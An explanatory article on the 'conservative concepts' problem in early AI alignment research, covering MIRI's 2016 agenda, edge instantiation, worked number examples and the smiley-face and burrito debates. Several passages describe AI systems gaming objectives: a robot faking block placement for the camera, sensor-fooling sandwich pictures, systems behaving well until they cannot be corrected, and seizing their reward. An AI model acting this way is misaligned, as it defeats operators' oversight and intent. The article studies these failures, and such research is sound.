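# The conservative concepts problem in early AI alignment research agendas

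## Goal specification and the research agendas of 2014 to 2016

The conservative concepts problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and operators intend. It concerns goals that a system learns from examples. For example, someone shows a system twenty burritos, and the system infers a rule for what counts as a burrito and makes an object that satisfies it. Many objects that nobody would want to eat may also satisfy the rule. A conservative concept is a rule narrow enough to exclude those objects but still include a burrito the system has never seen.

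Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a donor-funded institute in Berkeley, California, listed the problem in 2016 among eight they wanted solved before AI systems became much more capable. MIRI said in an August 2016 statement of its plans that technical progress on alignment had been its main goal since 2013. It favored the long-term, poorly understood parts of the subject, and much of its earlier work was mathematics about ideal reasoning and decision-making that was not tied to any particular kind of software. The list of eight came from a new program on machine learning, which was to take up about half of MIRI's research effort. MIRI hoped, in part, to draw machine-learning researchers into alignment work.

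### How a goal can fit every example and still fail

Goal specification means stating or teaching an objective so that a system that achieves it has done what its operators wanted. MIRI's researchers thought that writing out a complete objective by hand was close to impossible. The alternative was for the system to learn the objective from examples, but examples rarely single out one rule. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells a parable about a neural network that the US Army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in the pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network did suspiciously well by measuring brightness. The paper adds a similar case that the computer scientist Tom Dietterich recounted from his own laboratory. A classifier learned to sort insects on microscope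 slides with remarkable accuracy by using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed because people had prepared the slides for different insects on different days.

A wrong rule does limited damage while the system only labels the pictures it is given. It does more damage once the system acts on the rule and searches for things that score well under it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, described this problem in 2014, in a passage that Taylor and colleagues quote at the head of their section on conservative concepts. When the objective depends on only *k* of the *n* variables that describe a solution, Russell wrote, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may strongly dislike the solution.

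In a hypothetical case, a system has 1,000 grams of plastic and the goal of making as many smiling-face badges as it can. It learned the rule for what counts as a badge, "yellow disc, two dots, upturned curve", from examples that weighed between 15 and 25 grams. The rule fits every example but doesn't mention weight. The plastic yields 50 badges at 20 grams each and 66 at 15 grams. If the system can mold discs of a hundredth of a gram, it can make 100,000, so it scores highest by making yellow specks too small to serve as badges.

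The optimizer pushes weight to its extreme here because heavier badges use plastic that could make more badges. If engraving the back of a badge used none of the resources needed to make badges, the optimizer would not push the engraving in any direction. Russell's "often" can be read as allowing for such cases. But most things in the physical world draw on shared material, time or money, so variables are commonly linked in this way.

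The case also shows why a more capable system can do worse with a faulty rule. A cruder machine that could not mold anything below 15 grams would have made 66 good badges from the same rule. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a video game program that learns to maximize its score and stops playing as intended once it is good enough to find a glitch that earns more points.

### Edge instantiation, unforeseen maximum and context disaster

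Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the four authors, had been developing terms for these failures on Arbital, an explanatory website where he published most of his alignment writing between 2015 and 2017. Three of those terms recur in discussions of conservative concepts.

Edge instantiation is the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an extreme that looks weird to the people who set the goal. In an example from Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an operator tells a system to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water, and the system floods the workplace. An objective that rewards every additional bucket would produce this result. Even if the reward is capped, so that four or more buckets score 1 and anything less scores 0, the system can raise its chance of scoring 1 from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that repeatedly refill the cauldron in case something goes wrong. A ban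 on moving more than 50 kilograms also fails, since the system can build small helpers within the limit and have them move the rest. Yudkowsky hypothesizes that most simple patches will fail this way, with the optimum shifting from one extreme to the next, though a few failed patches make this only plausible, not proven.

An unforeseen maximum is an option that beats, on the stated objective, everything the programmer thought of, and that the programmer would not want. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* has a semi-formal version. Let *U* be the objective, *V* what the programmer really values, and π₁ the best option under *U* among those the programmer considered. The system searches a larger set, and that set contains an option π₀ for which

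E[*U* | π₀] > E[*U* | π₁], while E[*V* | π₀] ≪ E[*V* | π₁].

Here E[*U* | π] is the expected score if the system follows π, and ≪ means "far below". The example comes from a 2009 conference, where the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize the gain in compression of its sensory data over time, which he expected to produce science and art. Yudkowsky answered from the audience that a device which encrypts a regular stream of ones and zeros, and then reveals the key, would do far better. The stream looks random until the key arrives, and then it compresses to almost nothing. Edge instantiation adds the prediction that π₀ will usually be strange, which the definition does not require.

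A context disaster happens when a system that behaved well during development behaves badly after it gains abilities or options. In the example in Arbital's *Context disaster*, programmers train a system to produce smiles. While it is weak, the only way it can make anyone smile is to do its work well. Later it can administer heroin, which scores higher on the same objective. The mathematics is the same as for the unforeseen maximum, with "options during development" in place of "options the programmer considered". Arbital also includes cases in which a system behaves well on purpose until its programmers can no longer correct it. The problem can arise with learned goals as well as written ones, so it applies to concepts that a system learns from examples. It also limits what testing can establish, because good behavior in tests is evidence of good behavior later only to the extent that the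 two contexts are alike.

Most of this rests on thought experiments about machines that nobody had built. The evidence about people is stronger, since Schmidhuber made his proposal in earnest, as did Bill Hibbard, who suggested early on that AIs should learn to make people smile. A little evidence also came from working robots. In a comment on Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case he had heard from Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot learning. A robot that was supposed to put a block into a slot instead held it far from the slot, at a point where it looked on camera as if it were inside. Christiano thought the team had then fixed the problem by adding data on the position of the robot's joints. The failure was real, and an ordinary patch was enough in a weak system, but researchers disagreed about whether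 such patches would keep working.

### Task-directed AI and its need for concepts

Arbital describes three main ways to avoid edge instantiation. The first is a system whose goals cover everything people care about, so that no variable they value is left unconstrained. The second is a system that does not push its solutions to extremes (later called mild optimization), and the third is a system that avoids large effects on the world in general. The first is by far the most demanding, and MIRI postponed it in its machine-learning program in favor of task-directed AI.

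Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines a task-directed AGI as an artificial general intelligence (a system able to work across most fields, as people do) that follows a series of human orders, each achievable with bounded effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had called such a system a "genie", in contrast to a "sovereign" that pursues long-term aims on its own. In a talk that MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor, who led the program, gave "build a million houses" and "cure cancer" as suitable tasks. She considered learning human values and doing whatever people would approve of on reflection too abstract to count as a task. She hoped that systems limited to tasks could still avert global catastrophes, after which people could work on more ambitious designs under less time pressure. She called this plausible but said she was not confident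 of it.

The case for tasks is that the system can consult its operators before and during the work, that it needs only as much ability as the task requires, and that describing one task safely may be simpler than describing all of human value. Yudkowsky thought the gain was modest, writing on Arbital that the step from sovereign to task takes the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Christiano doubted that the gain was even that large. In the discussion below the page, he argued that the arrangement soon becomes impractical if people have to supply every medium- and long-term decision, and that a system that predicts what they would ask for can do without most of the consultation. In his comments on Yudkowsky's list of subproblems, he also preferred to let a system learn from human judgments of its plans how to avoid side effects and handle the other subproblems,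 whereas Yudkowsky expected that researchers would have to solve such problems themselves.

When a system's goal does not cover everything people value, more depends on how its concepts are specified. A system that understood everything people value would reject poisonous paint because it would know what poison does to them. A task-directed system may know this too and still have nothing in its goal that counts against the paint. Yudkowsky's running example is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The system should not paint everything in sight to be sure of including every car, or use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper. It needs a concept of a car and a concept of being painted pink, and the next order, to cure cancer, needs different concepts. Each time, the operators have to convey the boundaries of the concepts without relying on a general account of human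 values, and whatever those boundaries leave open is a free variable of the kind Russell described. Conservatism is the first open problem listed on Yudkowsky's page, which he posted in March 2016.

### The 2016 agenda

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* followed in the same year, by Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. It is a survey: for each problem the authors describe the difficulty, go through related work and suggest directions for research, and they report no experiments. It appeared again as a chapter, listed as Taylor (2020), in *Alignment for advanced machine learning systems*, when S. Matthew Liao included it in his collection *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The chapter's abstract is nearly the same as the original one, with the same eight research areas, although little direct work on conservative concepts had appeared in between. The eight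 are:

1. Inductive ambiguity identification: training a system to notice when its data leaves the right label open, and to ask.
2. Robust human imitation: training a system to imitate people who are doing complex and difficult work.
3. Informed oversight: training a system to act in ways that help a human overseer judge its performance accurately.
4. Generalizable environmental goals: tying a goal to the state of the world, so that fooling the sensors does not achieve it.
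5. Conservative concepts: training a classifier to exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases.
6. Impact measures: penalizing side effects without penalizing the intended effect.
7. Mild optimization: achieving a goal well enough and then stopping.
8. Averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's default reasons to deceive its operators or compete for resources.

Taylor and colleagues sort this research into two approaches. Value specification makes it easier to put the intended goal into the objective, while error tolerance aims at systems that avoid serious harm even when the objective is somewhat wrong. They do not assign each problem to one approach, and they acknowledge that the line between the two is blurry. The conservative concepts problem falls near that line, because a better boundary around "burrito" states the goal better, but the boundary is drawn tightly because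 researchers expect the learned rule to contain mistakes. In their conclusion, they group the problem with impact measures and mild optimization, as work that would help very capable systems to "fail gracefully" and let people test and modify them while they run.

"Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" sets a high bar for solutions. A method has to work for systems far more capable than those of 2016, and it can't depend on the system being ignorant of a fact it could discover or failing to think of some strategy. The crude badge machine would not qualify, since it was safe only because it could not mold small discs. The paper seeks the kind of guarantee under which a system makes "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. It also rules out methods too inefficient to use in practice, following Christiano's argument that if alignment techniques fail to keep pace with ability,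 a gap opens between what people can do safely with machine learning and what they can do efficiently. By these standards, a method that kept strange objects out of an ordinary classifier's category would be a first step at most.

### The 2014 agenda and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

This program's focus lay between those of two earlier ones. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote the first, "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests", at MIRI in 2014. It is mainly about developing a theory of reliable reasoning and decision-making that would apply to any design. One of its questions is how an ideal reasoner should treat a mathematical statement it has no time to prove. The terms "value specification", "error tolerance" and "inductive ambiguity identification" come from this paper.

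Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors wrote the second, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Google Research and OpenAI announced in 2016. They wanted problems that researchers could study experimentally with the machine learning of the day. The paper overlaps considerably with MIRI's list, and Christiano contributed to both. He co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and Taylor and colleagues thank him for many of their initial ideas. Taylor and colleagues say their own agenda focuses less on extending existing research and more on directions that few people had explored.

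Conservative concepts appear to be one of those directions. Taylor and colleagues discuss "Concrete Problems" under four of their eight headings: ambiguity identification, informed oversight, environmental goals and impact measures. Under conservative concepts they cite neither of the other agendas, so if a counterpart existed, they did not point to it. The closest idea they mention is what Amodei and colleagues call robustness to distributional change, where a system recognizes that an input differs from its training data and does something cautious, such as asking a person. That protects a system against unfamiliar inputs, but a system told to make a burrito chooses which unfamiliar thing to create, based on how the options score.

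## What makes a concept conservative

A system that chooses which unfamiliar thing to create needs a rule for which things belong to a given category. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a concept. It sorts possible objects into positive instances, which belong to the category, and negative instances, which don't. In an earlier essay, *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words*, Yudkowsky explained the term with labeled numbers. Someone who learns that 2, 8 and 14 are positive and 3, 9 and 23 are negative might guess that the concept is "even numbers".

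The learned concept remains a guess because many other concepts fit the same labels. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible concepts over the integers from 1 to 100, one for each way of including or excluding each number, and each label halves the number that still fit. Seven labels leave 2⁹³, or roughly 10²⁸. The learner needs another reason to pick one, usually that it is the simplest.

### Yudkowsky's definition and his number example

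Yudkowsky's definition, in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, requires a boundary around the positive instances of a concept that is "not only simple but also classifies as few instances as possible as positive". He had written an early version with both requirements by 16 March 2016, when Christiano quoted it in *To me, the most natural way*. Taylor had already worked on a version of the problem by July 2015, in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, though she didn't call it conservatism.

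The Arbital page introduces the idea with numbers. One person has a category in mind, and a learner asks about seven numbers. The person says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19, and no to 4, 14 and 28. Yudkowsky offers four rules that fit all seven answers:

- "All odd numbers" is simple.
- "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" is simple and conservative.
- "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and even more conservative.
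- "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is conservative but not simple.

The first rule also accepts −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are odd but otherwise unlike 3 or 19. They correspond to the yellow specks in the badge case.

If the person was thinking of the primes below 100, "all odd numbers" accepts 50 numbers in that range, 26 of them wrong. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" accepts nine and gets two wrong, 9 and 15. The prime rule accepts nothing wrong, but it leaves out 18 primes. Those omissions don't matter if the task is to produce one more number of the right kind, because 7, 11 and 17 are still available. The bare list can't be used for this task because it contains no new numbers.

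A narrow concept works best for tasks that need only some positive instances. Painting every car on Earth pink, by contrast, requires a concept that includes all cars, and a conservative concept would probably exclude the odd-looking ones.

For a physical task, the boundary has to enclose objects in the world rather than camera images, because two objects can look identical on camera while only one is safe to eat. Arbital's page therefore places the boundary around the causes of the sensor readings, as the system models them. Taylor and colleagues set this difficulty aside in their simplest case by assuming the system receives detailed 3D scans.

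### Scoring the trade-off

The two requirements pull against each other, and the definition doesn't say how much complexity a learner should accept for a smaller concept. A score makes the choice explicit. The score here is only an illustration, with invented description lengths, and Yudkowsky proposed nothing so specific:

score = *L* + *w* × 4 × log₂ *n*

*L* is the length of the rule's description in bits, *n* is how many integers from 1 to 100 the rule accepts, 4 is the number of positive examples, and *w* is the weight on smallness. The best rule is the one with the lowest score. Picking out one member of a set of *n* takes log₂ *n* bits, so someone who already knows the rule needs 4 × log₂ *n* bits to identify the four examples.

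| Rule | *n* | *L* | *w* = 0 | *w* = 1 | *w* = 4 | *w* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 50 | 3 | 3.0 | 25.6 | 93.3 | 138.5 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 10 | 10.0 | 22.7 | 60.7 | 86.1 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 13 | 13.0 | 24.2 | 57.9 | 80.4 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 27 | 27.0 | 35.0 | 59.0 | 75.0 |

The lowest-scoring rule is "all odd numbers" at *w* = 0, the odd numbers from 3 to 19 at *w* = 1, the primes at *w* = 4 and the bare list at *w* = 6. The lowest-scoring rule changes at weights of about 0.7, 2.1 and 4.3. The definition excludes the two ends, since a learner at *w* = 0 ignores size and one at *w* = 6 can't produce anything new. It provides no basis for choosing a weight between about 0.7 and 4.3, although that choice determines whether 9 and 15 count.

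Besides the weight, the definition leaves open the language in which the learner writes its rules, and description length depends on that language. A learner that has "prime" as a basic word can state the third rule briefly, while another would first have to define it. If that added three bits, for a total of 16, the prime rule wouldn't win at any weight.

A concept's size also depends on the range of numbers the learner counts over. "All odd numbers" accepts 50 of the integers up to 100, but 500,000 of the integers up to a million. Over the larger range, the learner prefers "odd numbers from 3 to 19" at any weight on size above about 0.11.

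*Open-Category Classification*, a later post on image classifiers, faced the same choice. It proposed adding a penalty for volume, the share of all possible inputs that a classifier assigns to known categories, to the usual penalties for errors and complexity. Cat pictures are such a tiny share of all possible images that the raw share would make no difference to the total, so the proposal needed a function to turn it into a penalty of useful size, which the post left unspecified. A commenter wondered what should govern the trade-off and tried multiplying the error by the volume, but then noticed that a classifier that labels everything "unknown" would get a perfect score because its volume is zero. Adding the terms avoids this problem, but someone still has to choose the weights.

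### The size principle

An independent argument for *w* = 1 is that the score then expresses the size principle from Joshua Tenenbaum's *A Bayesian framework for concept learning* (1999), an MIT doctoral thesis in cognitive science. Tenenbaum wanted to explain how people learn a concept from a few positive examples, which he thought formal models in psychology and machine learning had mostly ignored.

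The principle follows from Bayes' rule. The probability of a rule given the examples is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the examples under that rule. Suppose each extra bit of description halves the prior, making it proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, and the examples are drawn at random from the concept. Each example then has probability 1/*n*, and four of them have probability (1/*n*)⁴. The negative base-2 logarithm of the product is *L* + 4 × log₂ *n*, which is the score at *w* = 1, so the most probable rule has the lowest score. If the four rules in the table were the only possibilities, the odd numbers from 3 to 19 would have a probability of about 68%, the primes 23%, all odd numbers 9% and the bare list about 0.01%.

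If a wide rule were correct, it would be an unlikely coincidence for all the examples to fall in a narrow range. If the concept were all odd numbers up to 100, four random members would all fall between 3 and 19 only about once in 950 draws. Each further example in that range multiplies the odds in favor of the narrower rule by 50/9, or about 5.6. With the lengths in the table, the simpler rule is still ahead after two examples, and the narrower one overtakes it at the third.

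The argument depends on how the learner got its examples. The University of Edinburgh's *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 9* describes the number game Tenenbaum used, in which one person thinks of a set of numbers between 1 and 100 and shows some members chosen at random. In Yudkowsky's version, the learner chooses the numbers and the person only answers yes or no.

That difference removes the coincidence. The learner has no positive examples among the odd numbers above 19 because it never asked about any. All four rules predict the seven answers with certainty, so a rule's size no longer affects its probability, and the simplest rule is again the most probable. Researchers call the earlier arrangement strong sampling and this one weak sampling. An online demonstration from the Gureckis Lab lets users switch between them and see how the model's conclusions change.

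So the size principle can't fully justify conservatism, even in Yudkowsky's own example. The principle concerns which rule is probably true. Someone who wants a conservative concept may prefer the narrow rule even if they think the wide one is more probable, because acting on a rule that is too wide could be much worse than acting on one that is too narrow. A weight above 1 expresses that extra caution. At *w* = 4, the learner treats four examples as if they were sixteen.

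One option in Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples* is the strong-sampling approach, which searches for a simple set of good physical objects and assumes that the training examples are uniform samples from it. She called this assumption too strong.

She also pointed out that it favors the wrong things. When a learner counts possible arrangements of atoms, a highly ordered object has few variants, so the set can include such objects while barely growing, and the count itself would bring in edge cases. A reply below the post, about a related proposal to prefer objects with low information content, says that such a preference leads to "small, cold, crystalline" burritos.

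Another commenter argued that even staying close to a good example is dangerous if the learner measures distance atom by atom, since most of the arrangements nearest to an edible object would be toxic. Asking for a small concept therefore requires a measure of size that tracks the differences people care about.

### Whether a penalty on false positives is enough

A false positive is something that a rule accepts and shouldn't. In the comments on Arbital's page, a reader asked whether a conservative concept was just what a classifier learns when it avoids false positives while remaining simple. Machine-learning researchers already had generic ways to make one kind of error more expensive than another, and the reader wondered whether those would find conservative boundaries by default. Another commenter wrote the idea as a loss function, a quantity that training tries to make small:

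loss = 100(1 − λ) × false-positive rate + (1 − λ) × false-negative rate + λ × regularization

False negatives are cases that the rule wrongly rejects. Regularization is a penalty on complexity, weighted by λ, which is between 0 and 1. Wrongly accepting a case carries a hundred times the penalty of wrongly rejecting one.

Yudkowsky objected that every classifier is in some sense supposed to avoid false positives, so describing a conservative concept that way means little until someone says how it avoids them. He was concerned about training data that is ambiguous in ways its providers don't know about. The learner then lacks the information to work out what they meant by looking for the simplest rule that fits, so it has to stay very close to the positive examples to reduce the chance of a serious mistake.

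The number example supports him, at least when the learner measures the error rates on its training data. All four rules classify all seven numbers correctly, so both error rates are zero for every rule. The learner therefore chooses by the complexity term alone, which selects "all odd numbers". Raising the factor from 100 to a million changes nothing, because there are no errors for it to multiply.

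A stronger form of the objection, though, penalizes the errors that the learner expects on cases it hasn't seen. Under the size principle, 7, 11 and 17 are each about 99.99% likely to be positive, because only the bare list excludes them. The numbers 9 and 15 are each 77% likely to be positive, and 51 is 9% likely. If a false positive is penalized a hundred times as heavily as a false negative, the learner should accept a number only if it is more than about 99% likely to be positive, so it accepts exactly the primes from 3 to 19. With equal penalties it would also accept 9 and 15, and at 10,000 to 1 it would accept only the four examples.

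In this form the penalty does yield a conservative concept, but the penalty ratio replaces *w*, and the definition doesn't set its value either. The result also depends on the learner's probabilities. If the learner chose its own questions, as in Yudkowsky's version, the lengths in the table give "all odd numbers" a probability of about 99.1%. A learner with the 100-to-1 penalty would then accept every odd number, including 51. The penalty makes the learner cautious only where it already has doubts, but Yudkowsky was worried about ambiguities that nobody has noticed.

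The commenter who proposed the loss function partly recognized this. The commenter suggested that any difference between conservative concepts and such a classifier would come from detecting ambiguity and from KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the learner must either answer accurately or admit that it doesn't know. The 2016 agenda likewise suggests defining a conservative concept as the set of unambiguously positive instances.

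Taylor took a different approach in *Conservative classifiers* (2016). Her classifier rejects an input that is much more probable under the distribution expected in use than under the training distribution, regardless of how bad one kind of error is relative to another. It could reject 51 for being unlike the training data, even if every rule the learner had considered classified 51 as positive.

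### Choosing the most probable instance

Christiano doubted that the learner had to settle on a boundary. In a comment of 16 March 2016, he suggested keeping a probability distribution over what the concept might be and producing the thing most likely to be a positive instance, rather than the thing that looks most like a positive instance under a single rule.

His method works well in the number example. Apart from the four training numbers, the safest choices are 7, 11 and 17, which belong to every rule except the bare list of those four. The result is the same whether the examples were drawn at random or were answers to the learner's own questions, and no one has to set a weight or a cost ratio.

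The result depends on which rules the learner considers. If its only candidates were "odd" and "odd and greater than 2", 99 would be as certain as 7. Yudkowsky gave essentially this reply. Suppose the examples show that fresh food is positive and stale food negative. A learner looking for the highest probability might go far beyond the examples along whatever dimension separates fresh from stale, unless one of its hypotheses is that food can be too fresh. It might also learn to predict the person's judgments, then make a weird object whose appearance leaves the person certain of the wrong label.

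Yudkowsky acknowledged that a learner able to consider many hypotheses might turn out to be conservative in practice. But for systems not far above human ability, he thought it could be easier to engineer conservatism directly.

Three days later, Christiano went further in *It seems critical to distin…* (2016), arguing that researchers could leave conservatism to the learning algorithm. He assumed that the operators have a process they can actually run to judge whether an object is good. If the concept "definitely good" is easy to learn, a system rewarded by this process can learn the concept without anyone designing it, then use it to make definitely good objects and earn a high reward. He felt "hopeless" about the case where the operators have no such process and the system must extend the concept to new cases as they intended.

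Yudkowsky expected nearly the opposite. He thought generalizing cautiously from samples should be much simpler than building a judge that could recognize every poison, and he asked what would stop the system from seizing control of its reward or using poisons the judge's builders had never heard of. Christiano answered that the judge might need to be only modestly more powerful than the system it judged. If it checked about 1% of cases, it could use 50 times the system's resources on each check. He thought this was probably true but wasn't certain, and he said the biggest open problem in his own approach was finding a strategy by which the judge would win.

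The number example doesn't help decide between them, because the person can say whether 51 belongs. The case for a separate theory of conservative concepts is strongest when the operators can't reliably check the result.

### Whether conservative concepts are a natural kind

Taylor and colleagues want a concept of a screwdriver that falls somewhere between the simplest possible concept and a perfectly minimal one, and that matches people's intuitions about conservatism. The simplest description may let in many edge cases. With a perfectly minimal concept, the system accepts only the exact objects it has scanned. It can't duplicate any of them to the precision of the scan, so it may report that it is unable to make a new screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues admit that it is unclear what a reasonable conservative concept would be, and even whether such concepts are "a natural kind".

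Philosophers use the term "natural kind" for a grouping that reflects real structure in the world and so supports general conclusions. Gold is a standard example, because chemists who study a few samples learn about all gold. The contents of a kitchen drawer also form a group, but studying some of the items reveals little about the rest.

If conservative concepts are a natural kind, then some general procedure should choose the language, the measure of size and the weight for screwdrivers and food as well as for numbers. Researchers could look for the procedure in small, easily checked cases and expect it to carry over. Yudkowsky wrote on Arbital that he hoped the central notion of conservatism might be simple enough to have no loopholes, which depends on something like such a procedure existing. He also thought a simple and conservative concept might still contain some dangerous instances,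 which a powerful optimizer would then find.

If conservative concepts are not a natural kind, a method's success in one domain is weak evidence that it will work in the next. A weight that gives sensible screwdrivers might give poisonous food, so someone would have to adjust the method for each new task. That person would need to know which differences matter, for instance that a handle's color can vary freely but the amount of a toxin can't. The operators had hoped that conservatism would spare them from listing such things. "Conservative" would then mean little more than "leaves out whatever the operators would object to", which restates the problem of goal specification. Methods tuned to one domain could still be useful there, but they couldn't support the general guarantees that Taylor and colleagues wanted for very capable systems.

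The number example is mild evidence for the pessimistic view, since the language, the measure and the weight can each change the winner and nothing in the example favors one setting. Tenenbaum's work is evidence against that view. People generalize from a few examples in regular ways, and a single model reproduces much of that behavior, with boundaries that the Gureckis Lab describes as "neither too narrow nor too broad", so human intuitions about a sensible boundary are not arbitrary. But this regularity is in how people guess what someone else has in mind, and it doesn't follow that the same boundaries would be safe for a powerful optimizer to search. Taylor and colleagues left the question open and suggested that much of their proposed research could aim to work out what a good conservative concept is.

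## The examples used to motivate the problem

Researchers had no general account of what makes a concept's boundary sensible, so they argued about conservative concepts through examples. The four that recur are smiling faces, burritos, screwdrivers and sandwiches. The smiling faces example is the oldest and comes from a dispute that began years before anyone used the term "conservative concept".

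### Smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted AI systems to have learned values instead of laws. He thought that laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots would always be ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he proposed that simple machines first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they weren't. Hibbard himself warned that a machine rewarded for average happiness might adopt an extreme solution and cause the deaths of unhappy people.

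In May 2003 Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a machine could also satisfy the learned rule with a euphoric drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered that an intelligent machine would develop a richer model, in which human happiness goes with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that babies start out loving their mothers for warmth, milk and smiles, and that their values grow richer as they learn more about their mothers. He also wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

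By 2006 the example had changed from mannequins to molecular pictures. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with Hibbard's values would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces". As with the plastic badges, a system that maximizes the number of smiles would make each one as small as the rule allows. In an email, *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognition system more accurate than a person, which such pictures would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the scenario contradicted itself because it required a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a molecular picture from a human face.

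Yudkowsky (2006) replied to the email the next day that Hibbard was judging the machine's stupidity by how far it departed from what Hibbard himself wanted. Even a galaxy-sized network trained on the army's tank photographs could have learned to measure brightness, which is a mistake only relative to what the programmers intended. The rule would be part of the machine, not an instruction it could reject if the results looked wrong. He also thought the correction would come too late. Nobody would have occasion to label a molecular face "not a smile" until the machine was strong enough to make one, and by then the programmers' frowns would count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

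In *Magical Categories* (2008), Yudkowsky restated this as an argument about training data. A learner is trained on three smiles labeled positive and eight other items (frowns, cats and vehicles) labeled negative. It is then given eleven new items, including one more human smile and two molecular smiley faces. Two rules can both fit all the training labels even though one accepts only the human smile among the new items and the other also accepts the molecular faces. There are 2,048 ways to label the eleven new items as positive or negative, and each is produced by some rule that fits the training labels equally well.

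Which rule the learner adopts depends on how it generalizes. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 65,536 bits, and no extra bit marks it as a smile. People supply that judgment without noticing. Yudkowsky pointed out that someone sorting artworks might say the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, although it is only paint. Hibbard excluded molecular smiles because he knew what he wanted his machine to do, but the labeled faces didn't contain that information.

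A superintelligence could tell a molecular picture from a face, as Hibbard said, but it might still accept either, just as a cashier can tell a ten-dollar bill from two fives and accept either. Yudkowsky's data sets show only that the wrong rule also fits the labels, and a learner might still choose the right one. He attributed the choice to the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference among rules that fit the same data. Conservatism is a proposal for what that bias should be. A learner that keeps its concept small would exclude the molecular faces because they are unlike the three positive examples, even if nobody had thought of such pictures in advance.

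On Arbital, Yudkowsky later wrote that such a learner might aim for smiles on the heads of actual humans who feel pleasure. If the system also kept to familiar methods, it might give people heroin and breed more people through pregnancy. He thought this was significantly closer to the intended goal than molecular faces, but he didn't call it a solution.

The harm that remains comes from the choice of goal. Hibbard cared about happiness and treated smiles as evidence of it, so a system with a narrower concept of a smile would still maximize the evidence. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that even if the machine classified every human facial expression as Hibbard would, it could wire one person's face into a permanent smile and make copies. By then Hibbard had revised his proposal so that people's agreement would keep updating the machine's concept of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine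 could mass-produce whatever it classified as people agreeing.

### Burritos

The burrito problem avoids both difficulties, because the operators want the object itself and want only one. They ask the system for a real burrito that is safe to eat. To convey what they mean, they show it five burritos and five other things.

A learner that looks for the simplest rule adds a condition only if the rule would otherwise misclassify an example. When none of the five negative examples is a poisoned burrito, adding "and not poisonous" makes the rule longer without correcting any error, so the learner leaves it out. It might then accept a burrito containing botulinum toxin, because the toxin, like food, is mostly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen.

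The operators can add a burrito containing botulinum to the negative examples. On Arbital, Yudkowsky doubted that this would teach the system to avoid ricin, or that adding a ricin example as well would teach it to avoid radioactive iodine-131. The three have little in common apart from the harm they do. Botulinum toxin blocks signals from nerves to muscles, ricin stops cells from making proteins, and iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland and irradiates it. A rule against dangerous proteins would cover the two toxins but miss iodine-131, which behaves chemically like the iodine in iodized salt.

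Good examples can cover dangers that nobody has thought of, while each poisoned example covers only a danger that someone already has. The five good burritos contain no botulinum, ricin or iodine-131, and no toxin that chemists will first identify in ten years. If the learner stays close to these burritos on every property it can represent, it excludes all four poisons without having seen any of them. Yudkowsky hoped that showing the system harmless burritos could replace some of the work of imagining poisons.

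The operators still have to show the learner burritos that differ in whatever may safely differ. If all five burritos contain black beans, the learner has no more reason to accept pinto beans than to accept an unfamiliar toxin. Choosing varied examples is easier than listing poisons, partly because omissions do less harm. Forgetting pinto beans makes the menu dull, whereas forgetting a poison can kill someone. The examples also have to be safe, because if all five burritos contain a slow poison that nobody has detected, a conservative concept preserves it.

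### Real food and convincing pictures

In any physical task, the concept's boundary has to enclose the causes of the camera images, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. The robot that held a block so that it appeared to be in the slot passed a test based on images, although the block wasn't in the slot.

Taylor and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a sandwich example, under the separate heading of environmental goals. A system has to put food in a room, and it learns whether it has succeeded from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button. In state A, it puts a sandwich in the room. In state B, it puts a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricks the person into pressing the button. The readings are the same in both states. Operators could keep adding sensors, but Taylor and colleagues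 expect a highly capable system to find ways around them.

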